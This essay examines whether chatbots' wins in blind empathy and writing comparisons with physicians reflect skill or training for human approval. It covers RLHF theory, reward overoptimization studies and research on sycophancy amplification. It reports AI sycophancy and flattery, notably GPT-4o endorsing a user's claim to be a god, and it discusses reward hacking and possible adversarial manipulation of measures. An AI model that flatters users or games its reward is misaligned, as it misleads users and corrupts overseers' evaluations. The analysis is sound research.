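# Why preference-trained models win human preference comparisons

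## Training on human ratings and blind comparisons with people

Developers use preference training to shape an AI assistant's answers. They collect judgments about which of two answers is better, then train a language model to give answers like the preferred ones. Almost every widely used chatbot has gone through some form of preference training. Since 2023, researchers have also regularly run studies in which people rate text by a chatbot and text by a doctor, counselor or other person without knowing who wrote which. The chatbot usually gets higher ratings. These results have drawn the most attention in empathy and writing, where there is no answer key and readers' ratings are often the only measure of quality.

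Developers who train models on human ratings and researchers who run blind comparisons give people nearly the same task, which is to read a prompt and two answers to it and pick one. Much of the disagreement over what the models' wins mean comes from this similarity.

### From base model to assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Given a medical question, a base model may answer it or may just as plausibly continue with a second question, since both occur on the forums it learned from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate those answers. After this stage, the model replies to what the user asked.

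Training a model to imitate good answers requires someone to produce those answers first, and judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is one of the core intuitions behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known kind of preference training, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF. The developer generates two answers to the same prompt with a fine-tuned version of the model and shows both to an annotator, a person whose judgments will be used in training. The annotator marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers usually reduce the mark to a record of which answer won. The winning answer can still be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

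Annotators rely on written instructions from the companies that hire them as well as on their own taste. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and they include pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. But such guidance leaves out much of what people want from an assistant. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert uses the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model. He argues that developers turn to preferences when a question has no right answer to train on, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

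A few thousand or a few million recorded choices cannot cover every answer a model might give. Developers therefore use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, its reward. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

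Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. If there is no gap, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The model can then score answers that no person has read.

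In the last step, optimization, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers that people compared.

What the assistant learns to produce depends on what went into that single score. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the layout of the rating screen. The formula does not distinguish an answer that won because it was kinder from one that won because it was longer.

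### Where the signal comes from in 2026

This account fits the assistants of 2022 well but those of 2026 only partly. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 7* that in the early years of RLHF, people were the only source of good answers and reliable feedback. Once GPT-4-class models arrived in 2023, developers could have an AI judge label the pairs instead, and this became the default after some debate about whether it worked. Price was a major reason. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent.

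Other rewards involve no comparison. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and reward the model when the answer is right. For tasks that are harder to check, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a given prompt. The blog post *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual form, in which an AI judge scores the answer on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. A rubric for a reply to a frightened patient might give three points for naming the symptoms that require a trip to the emergency room and one point for acknowledging the fear.

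Current models are trained only partly on human ratings, because they also learn from AI judgments. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

The shift probably matters less for empathy and prose than for mathematics. A program can check a sum, but it can't judge a condolence message, so the reward for writing one has to come from somebody's preference or a stand-in for it. The AI judge is typically a chat model that was itself trained on preferences, so human approval would still reach the new model indirectly, though it may be somewhat distorted. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but systematically biased. The published comparisons with doctors mostly used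 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 dates from a time when human data was, on Lambert's account, a central driver of progress, so the simple description is close to accurate for that model.

### Inside a blind comparison

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, April 2023) set the pattern for these comparisons. Its human text came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers answer. Moderators verify the credentials of the health professionals. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from October 2022, each with a reply from a verified physician. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so no physician could have used it. In late December the researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, running GPT-3.5, and saved the reply.

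Five licensed health professionals, from fields including pediatrics, internal medicine and oncology, rated the replies, with three raters for each question. To keep them blind to the source, the researchers put the replies in random order, labeled them "response 1" and "response 2", and cut revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each rater read the full question and both replies, chose the better reply, and then scored both on five-point scales for "the quality of information provided" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

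A source's win rate is the share of such paired comparisons in which raters prefer its text. With 195 questions and three raters each, there were 585 comparisons, and the chatbot won 78.6% of them. (In the Bradley-Terry formula that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.3.) The separate scores pointed the same way:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
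| Replies rated empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean empathy score, 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

In one exchange, a user had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if the user would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that call for medical attention, and closed by reassuring the user that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT, and they scored it 4.67 for empathy against 2.33 for the physician. In another exchange, about a blow to the head, the raters gave the physician's bare list of warning signs the higher score for quality of information, 4.67 against 4.33, but still unanimously preferred ChatGPT, so the information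 scores don't explain that preference.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters could have mistaken length for empathy, and they checked how the chatbot did against longer physician replies. Its win rate fell to 71.4% against replies longer than the median and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. But the check doesn't show what would happen at equal length, because the longest quarter of physician replies begins at only 62 words, whereas three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168.

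Other features of the design limit what the win rate can show. All five raters were coauthors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues list as a possible source of bias, and none was the patient who had asked the question. The raters were not told which reply came from a machine, but a careful reader could probably have guessed from the style. The physicians were volunteers writing on a public forum and had no reason to expect that anyone would rate their bedside manner.

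The rater problem, at least, does not explain the result. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) recruited 1,454 American adults online to rate replies to 65 of the same questions. Each participant read one question with one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.60. The study was not blind, since the researchers told every participant, sometimes falsely, that a chatbot or a physician had written the reply. Replies scored higher when people believed a physician had written them, but ChatGPT's replies outscored the physicians' under either label.

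### How general the finding is

Later studies changed nearly every part of the design. Researchers have compared models with surgeons, nurses, hospital complaints staff and mental health professionals, and have used clinicians, medical students, patients and laypeople as raters. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired freelancers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Their replies should be harder for a model to beat than two lines from a busy physician. Raters gave the freelancers' replies an average empathy score of 3.71, while the averages for three language models were between 4.14 and 4.20.

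The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people rate AI text as more empathic than human text, but rate the same text lower when they think an AI produced it. A second review, by Gueorguieva and colleagues, including Ong, gives the figures behind the first conclusion: 19 effect sizes, all favoring AI, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54.

Hedges' g exists because studies use different scales. A difference of one point means little on a ten-point scale and a good deal on a five-point one. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores around their average:

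$$g = J \times \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{AI}} - \text{mean}_{\text{human}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A g of 0.54 means the average AI reply scored a little over half a standard deviation above the average human reply. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time.

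Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, considered only health care and questions from real patients. They first counted results across the 15 studies they found. In 13, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. The two exceptions both concerned dermatology. This count shows the direction of the results but not their size, because narrow and large wins count equally.

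For size, Howcroft and colleagues pooled the studies with usable data. There were again 13 of these, though not the same 13, because the pool includes one of the dermatology studies and leaves out one that favored AI. The standardized mean difference, a measure built like Hedges' g, came to 0.87. They translate it into a 73% chance that people would find ChatGPT more empathic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head match. (The match with the 73% in the Bradley-Terry example is a coincidence; this figure comes from the spread of ratings and not from a reward model.)

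Individual results vary widely around the average of 0.87, from −0.99, a sizable win for dermatologists, to 2.08 in a study of replies to patient complaints. Ayers and colleagues' result, 1.91, is near the top. The reviewers' I² statistic is 97%, which means they attribute almost all of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore an unreliable estimate of the size of the AI advantage in general, though the direction of the effect is much better established.

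The reviewers also acknowledge that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated, homemade measures, most often a single question. The raters were always observers rather than the people who had received the reply. Only two studies had clinicians answer their own patients with access to the records.

### Construct and confound

Ayers and colleagues' study set out to measure two qualities, or constructs, which were empathy and the quality of medical information. Neither has a unit or a measuring instrument, so the researchers relied on raters' scores and assumed that the scores would follow the constructs. Empathy is difficult to measure this way because the word has several meanings. Mark Davis, a psychologist interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, distinguishes understanding another person's point of view, sharing the person's emotion, and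 caring about the person's welfare, and wants researchers to name the one they mean. A single item about "empathy or bedside manner" does not specify which one is being rated. It also cannot measure the author's feelings, since the rater sees only a text. Howick (2025) makes a related point in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, a newspaper-style essay about a review he coauthored. He writes that the studies assessed whether replies sounded empathic, not whether they led to better outcomes.

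A confound is something other than the trait being measured that affects the score and could explain the result instead. Length is the most obvious candidate. If raters give any long reply higher marks for empathy, a chatbot that writes four times as much will win on empathy without being more empathic.

Preference training is a less obvious possible confound. Developers trained the chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the study then scored it on the same kind of choice. The physicians on Reddit had no comparable preparation. But training for a task does not by itself invalidate a test of it. If years of human judgments taught the model to notice fear and respond to it well, the training is how it acquired the skill. It is a confound only to the extent that it raised the scores in another way, by teaching the model whatever pleases people comparing two texts, whether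 or not that has much to do with empathy or good writing. The question is how much each effect contributed to the models' advantage.

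## The case that the wins measure optimization for approval

On one view, the models win largely because they have learned what pleases people who compare two texts. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Preference training raises the approval that a model's answers can expect from people like the annotators.
2. A blind comparison scores approval.
3. Approval responds to features of a text other than the construct, such as its length, its tone or its agreement with the reader.
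4. Nobody optimized the human writers for approval in this way.

The conclusion is that the model's margin of victory overstates its advantage in skill. The model could still be more empathic than a physician, but by less than the margin suggests. The conclusion holds only if training has pushed the other features above the level found in human text, which the premises make likely but don't guarantee.

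The premise about scoring is true almost by definition, since approval means a rater's favorable judgment, whatever its cause. The premise about the human writers is strongest for volunteers answering strangers on Reddit. It is weaker for professional writers, because editors and readers have spent years rewarding them for pleasing prose, though not through hundreds of thousands of paired comparisons.

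A July 2026 article in Quartz applies this argument to studies of empathy. It points out that chatbots side with their users more readily than people do, and suggests that this agreeableness "may be what the empathy studies were rewarding". On this account, training a chatbot to please its users makes its answers longer and more flattering, and raters score such answers as warm. The article adds that the raters had nothing at stake, so a reply only had to sound caring to satisfy them. It also treats length as the established cause of ChatGPT's advantage in Ayers and colleagues' study, but that study's check against longer physician replies does not settle how much length contributed.

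Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make much the same argument about chatbots in general in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of cases in which models raise their reward without doing what their developers wanted. They argue that training reduces many human values to one number, which captures easily detected features such as verbosity and politeness better than it captures truthfulness. Optimization then favors wordiness because it is easier for a model to become wordier than wiser. They expect the same pattern when AI judges replace human annotators, except that the model then learns the judge's blind spots. They are writing about training, though, and do not apply the argument to contests between chatbots and doctors.

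### Win rate as the target of training

A blind comparison produces a win rate. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that a win rate is the only way to score a model using preference data alone. Their proof starts from the recorded comparisons and requires a score to meet two conditions.

The condition they call preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt and one fixed answer on each side. In that case, the score must rise whenever the model's answer becomes more likely to win. The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to count prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers in proportion to how often each occurs. Without it, a model could earn credit for a wonderful answer that it almost never gives. Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

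$$\text{score} = \text{average of } h\big(P(\text{model's answer beats opponent's answer})\big)$$

The average runs over prompts and both sides' answers, and h is any function that increases with the probability. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. If h converts the probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the Bradley-Terry formula turns the score into the average gap between the model's reward and the opponent's. The model can't affect the opponent's reward, so maximizing its own average reward, as RLHF does, also maximizes the gap. RLHF is therefore a form of win-rate optimization, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

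During training, a model's answer is typically compared with another answer from the same model or a similar one, whereas in a study it may be compared with a physician's. Zhang and Ranganath show that this difference doesn't affect the ideal outcome if the Bradley-Terry formula holds and there is no penalty, because the same model maximizes the win rate against every opponent. A developer who only compared a model's answers with each other would therefore also be preparing it to compete with physicians, provided the study's raters had the same preferences as the training annotators.

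Win rate still doesn't measure quality, because the data don't record why an answer won. Concluding from a higher win rate that a model is more empathic requires an assumption from outside the data.

Real training also falls short of the ideal the theory describes. Zhang and Ranganath trained a small language model on two public preference datasets, using another model as the judge to label the pairs and score the results. Depending on the settings, the RLHF versions beat the model they started from in 55% to 70% of comparisons, noticeably less than the theory predicts. The win rate depended more on how well the optimization had gone on the training data than on the choice of objective. DPO aims at the same ideal model as RLHF, but its training loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. SFT on the winning answers raises the win rate only by a limited amount, which depends on how much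 the starting model's answers differ in appeal. The premise that training raises approval therefore fairly describes what developers try to do, but the size of the increase has to be measured.

### How training reweights answers

The starting model, usually one that has been through SFT, can give many different answers to a prompt, each with some probability. In its standard form, RLHF looks for new probabilities that maximize

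$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta} \times \text{KL divergence}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards. β is the optimization pressure. When β is large, the penalty is small and the model can move further toward high-reward answers. (Zhang and Ranganath use β for the inverse, the strength of the penalty.)

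At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any improvement. This means that r(y) − (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal trained model is the starting model with each answer reweighted by exp(β × reward). At β = 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer 2.72 times as likely relative to the others. An answer that was impossible before training remains impossible. Real algorithms only approximate this solution, but it makes the effect of optimization easy to calculate.

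### An invented example

Suppose a study sets out to measure the soundness of medical advice. Each answer is either strong or weak on that construct and either warm or plain in tone. Annotators like both strength and warmth, and each adds 1 to the reward. The starting model shows each trait half the time, independently of the other. Training at β = 1 then has this effect:

| Kind of answer | Reward | Weight | Share before training | Share after training |
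|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and plain | 0 | 1.00 | 25% | 7% |
| Strong and plain | 1 | 2.72 | 25% | 20% |
| Weak and warm | 1 | 2.72 | 25% | 20% |
| Strong and warm | 2 | 7.39 | 25% | 53% |

The shares of strong answers and warm answers both rise from 50% to 73%. Training has made the model's medical advice better and more pleasant to read.

Suppose the model now competes with human professionals whose answers are strong 80% of the time and, independently, warm 30% of the time. The raters have the same tastes as the annotators, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The model wins 48% of comparisons before training and 58% after, even though the trained model gives strong answers less often than the professionals do. A researcher who read the win rate as a measure of sound advice would wrongly conclude that the trained model advises better than the professionals.

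If the professionals had also been warm 73% of the time, the trained model would have won about 49% of the comparisons instead of 58%.

Under greater optimization pressure, at β = 2, the model's advice is strong 88% of the time and warm 88% of the time, so it is now better than the professionals' advice. The model wins 64% of comparisons, though it would win 52% against equally warm professionals. The win rate now correctly favors the model but still exaggerates how much better its advice is.

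The example assumes that the study was not meant to measure warmth. That is reasonable if the study is about the soundness of advice, but much less obvious if it is about empathy or bedside manner. If warmth is part of what the study was meant to measure, the 58% is not exaggerated. Whether warmth should count can't be settled by arithmetic.

### Which traits training increases

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which traits the reweighting makes more common. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, the change in the trait's frequency is

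$$\text{frequency after} - \text{frequency before} = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(g(y),\, e^{\beta r(y)}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive, and the trait becomes more common, exactly when answers with the trait have above-average weights. In the invented example, the formula gives an increase of 23 percentage points for warmth, as in the table.

Training can make a trait more common even when annotators don't reward it. Suppose annotators prefer warm answers and don't care about length, but 80% of the starting model's warm answers are long, compared with 20% of its plain ones. If training raises the share of warm answers from 50% to about 73%, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 64%.

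The size of the shift also depends on how much the starting model's responses vary. For a trait with frequency p, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), so training hardly affects a trait that the model almost always or almost never shows. Shapira and colleagues use this to explain why a model that is sure of a fact should be hard to push into agreeing with a user's mistake.

Under weak optimization pressure, a trait becomes more common if answers that have it earn a higher average reward than answers that lack it. Under strong pressure, a few answers with exceptional rewards can outweigh the average. For example, if a prompt contains a false belief, answers that agree with the user might always score 1, while answers that correct the user score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and training at β = 0.1 makes it more common. At β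 = 1, the rare corrections that score 5 get enough weight that training makes correction more common instead. Stronger optimization therefore does not always increase the traits that annotators prefer on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards back to annotators' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds across such pairs determines which answer the reward favors. The reward can therefore favor correction even when annotators favor agreement in most pairs, if they favor correction strongly enough in the rest. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias toward agreement is greater when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief it expresses.

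Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

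They then increased the optimization pressure with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. A larger N produced more agreement with the user's error where the rewards had favored agreement, and less where they had favored correction. A model trained by reinforcement learning also showed more sycophancy, or agreement with users' mistakes, than its SFT version.

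These results support the mechanism, but they don't show that approval generally conflicts with accuracy, since corrections earned higher rewards on most of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge a confound in an appendix. The instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style as well as more agreement, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the gap might therefore reflect a preference for encouragement. That would weaken the finding about agreement, but it would still be a preference for something other than accuracy.

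### When reward and human approval part

The derivation treats the reward as human approval, and the argument about wins then concerns whether approval is the same as quality. Both steps can introduce error. The scoring gap is the difference between a reward model's score and the approval of actual people, and the quality gap is the difference between that approval and quality. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", which covers both gaps.

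Most of the research on optimizing too hard concerns the scoring gap. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments to trace the effect would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They used its judgments on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers against a proxy alone and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

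As optimization continued, the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then leveled off and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They fitted the gold score with two simple curves, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the methods. Roughly, a sets how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and b sets how strongly the trend bends downward. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

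Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

Similar evidence comes from real human judgments. Lambert recounts in *Over Optimization* that researchers at Anthropic split a set of human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used in training no longer raised the assistant's score on the other.

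DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare answers from DPO-type models with the human-written answers in a dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate followed the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

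Recent work makes the role of data more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in gold score that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. If data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the possible gain by only about 41%. If K is much larger than ln M, the extra freedom mostly lets the model exploit the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found a close fit. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge standing in for people was itself a model.

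A model that had exploited its reward model's errors at the expense of human approval would do badly with new human raters, so the scoring gap in this research doesn't prove that chatbots' wins are hollow. When chatbots win with raters who had no part in their training, the scoring gap can't have undone the gains from training, though it may have reduced them. The wins can overstate skill only if there is a quality gap.

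### When approval and quality part

Gao and colleagues say that their experiments do not capture the quality gap. They define their gold score as the truth, whereas a person may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Measuring the gap requires a standard other than the raters' approval, and research on empathy and writing usually lacks one.

This has happened conspicuously in at least one widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, using a reward that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert reports, from OpenAI's own account, that users preferred the new version in A/B tests, while expert testers thought it "felt off". OpenAI released it on April 25 and withdrew it three days later, after it had endorsed almost anything users told it, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Real people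 preferred the new version in the tests, so the scoring gap alone can't explain the failure. But the case is famous because it was extreme, so it is little help in estimating the quality gap in an ordinary reply to a worried patient.

The same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers. Lambert recounts that the entry was an experimental version tuned for Arena voters. Its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower. The two versions may have differed in substance as well as style, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of style, but it suggests that a developer can gain a lot of approval by aiming at a particular kind of voter.

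These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. The law covers several mechanisms, and the case against the wins doesn't depend on all of them. Manheim and Garrabrant proposed four categories of mechanism in 2018. Gao and colleagues apply these categories to the scoring gap, but they also fit the quality gap.

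- **Regressional:** The measure equals quality plus something unrelated, so part of any improvement in the measure is improvement in the unrelated part. If the two are independent and normally distributed, quality's expected share of the gain is its variance divided by the total variance. The invented example works in a similar way. Strength and warmth vary equally in the starting model, and exactly half of the gain in reward is a gain in strength.
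- **Causal:** The measure responds to a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
- **Extremal:** The measure tracks quality over the usual range of answers and fails outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a few hundred words and worse after that. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason their gold scores eventually fell.
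- **Adversarial:** The model actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the models of 2022, but warned that more capable ones might do it.

The regressional and causal mechanisms are enough to support the conclusion that the margins are too large. Both are compatible with a model that improves throughout training, but by less than its ratings suggest. A critic who claims that preference training made the models' empathy or prose worse while their ratings rose would need evidence of something stronger, such as the extremal mechanism.

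## The case that pleasing readers is the skill

The argument for discounting the wins assumes that what raters approve of differs from what a study sets out to measure. That is easy to imagine for medical facts, but harder for a reply meant to comfort someone or a story meant to be enjoyed, because comfort and enjoyment happen in the reader. Some researchers therefore defend the ratings by arguing that pleasing the reader is most of the job for such texts. Defenders can also point out that doctors and novelists learn from people's reactions, and nobody thinks less of their skill for it.

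### Feeling understood as the construct

Perceived partner responsiveness, a construct from research on close relationships, suits this defense. Alonso-Ferres, Valor-Segura and Williamson (2025) define it in *Spanish adaptation of the perceived responsiveness and insensitivity scale* as the extent to which people feel understood, validated and cared for by an intimate partner, and they describe a robust literature linking it to better relationships. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) defines the construct by what the person who confided believes the partner's response showed, which makes that person the judge.

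Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, explains why researchers study how people perceive their partner's behavior as well as the behavior itself. Many studies have found that believing support is available predicts well-being better than objective indicators of support do. He concludes that "feeling supported is more important than being supported". In his own research on married couples, one spouse's high regard contributed to the other's happiness only to the extent that the other felt it. Reis adds that actual support still matters because it helps to create the perception. But if the benefit comes from feeling supported, asking people how a reply makes them feel comes close to measuring that feeling directly.

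Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, apply this reasoning to chatbots. They focus on how a language model's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, and set aside whether the model can be empathic. They argue that human welfare could improve if AI helps more people feel heard and cared for. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT's expressions of empathy didn't decline with repetition, exclude strangers or favor one group over another. Wenger, Cameron, Orlandi and Inzlicht (2025), in *What's so special about human empathy?*, likewise recommend weighing what human and AI empathy each offer the recipient in a given situation, and deny that either is essentially superior.

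David Hume made the corresponding defense of popular writing much earlier, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He argued that the rules of composition are general observations about what has pleased readers in all countries and ages. His examples include the Italian poet Ariosto, who mixed the serious with the comic and kept interrupting his own stories. Hume thought Ariosto pleased readers in spite of these habits, but argued that if the pleasure did come from them, critics would have to stop calling them faults. By the same reasoning, a critic who thinks readers are wrong to enjoy a chatbot's prose has to explain why.

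### Whose approval, and when

This defense treats the recipient's approval as part of the skill being measured, but a blind comparison often records someone else's. None of the raters in Ayers and colleagues' study was the patient who had asked the question. Inzlicht and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that a highly proficient expression of empathy could still fail to move its recipient.

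Later experiments have addressed part of the problem. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one in which participants wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI. They felt more heard and better understood after an AI's reply than after a person's, although an AI label lowered their ratings too.

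A single message from a stranger is very different from support within a marriage. Reis's construct concerns how a partner responds to what is central to a person. He considers it more important that a partner respects one's commitment to raising children with a social conscience than that the partner admires one's passion for sushi. A chatbot or a physician on Reddit who has seen one paragraph can respond only to what that paragraph reveals. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) similarly points out that the evidence comes from replies to short emotional passages. The written form is not necessarily the weakness. Jason D'Cruz, a coauthor of *In praise of empathic AI*, argues in a comment on Inzlicht's blog that the love letters of Heloise and Abelard were no less empathic for being written, though he too sees important shortcomings in the studies.

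Feeling cared for also involves a belief about who is responding. A recipient who doesn't know that a response came from an AI may feel cared for by a person who doesn't exist. A blind rating may therefore record a feeling that would weaken if the recipient knew the source. Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without telling users.

Hume also thought that a first reading produces a "flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses judgment, and that a critic should read an important work more than once. He described a florid, superficial kind of beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. Raters who read a text only once will overrate it if it has this kind of beauty. Researchers could test whether chatbots' replies have it by asking the same people to reread them, or to read fifty in a row.

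Hume also denied that every reader's judgment carries equal weight. His standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap. Practiced readers might similarly notice a stock phrase or a borrowed plot that most raters miss.

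Hume treats whether a particular critic has the necessary qualities as a question of fact, so experts are not right simply because of their title. He also allows for differences of taste in which neither side is at fault, such as preferring Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty. A disagreement between professional writers and ordinary readers therefore counts against the ordinary readers only if it comes from inexperience or inattention rather than temperament.

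Hume's reasoning favors judging a supportive reply from the recipient's point of view. An orator writes for a particular audience, so a critic from another age or nation has to imagine being in that audience's situation. Similarly, a physician rating a reply to a frightened patient would have to imagine being afraid and not knowing whether the symptom is serious.

### Learning from people's reactions

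Defenders can accept that preference training produced the chatbot's manner and still regard that manner as a skill, because people also develop skills, including most social ones, by learning from others' reactions. A medical student sees a patient flinch and chooses different words the next time. A novelist cuts the chapter where early readers lost interest. In 2022, the psychologists Shamay-Tsoory and Hertz proposed a model of how people learn empathic responses from feedback.

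This is a good reply to anyone who infers from "trained to please" that a model has no real skill, but it doesn't establish that the model learned the skill. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), a founding paper on how to interpret test scores, discusses a comparable problem with coaching. An intelligence test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching for it also improves pupils' intellectual performance in school, but it is a poor measure if the coaching raises only their test scores. The pupils learned from coaching in both cases, so the test's validity depends on whether anything besides the score improved.

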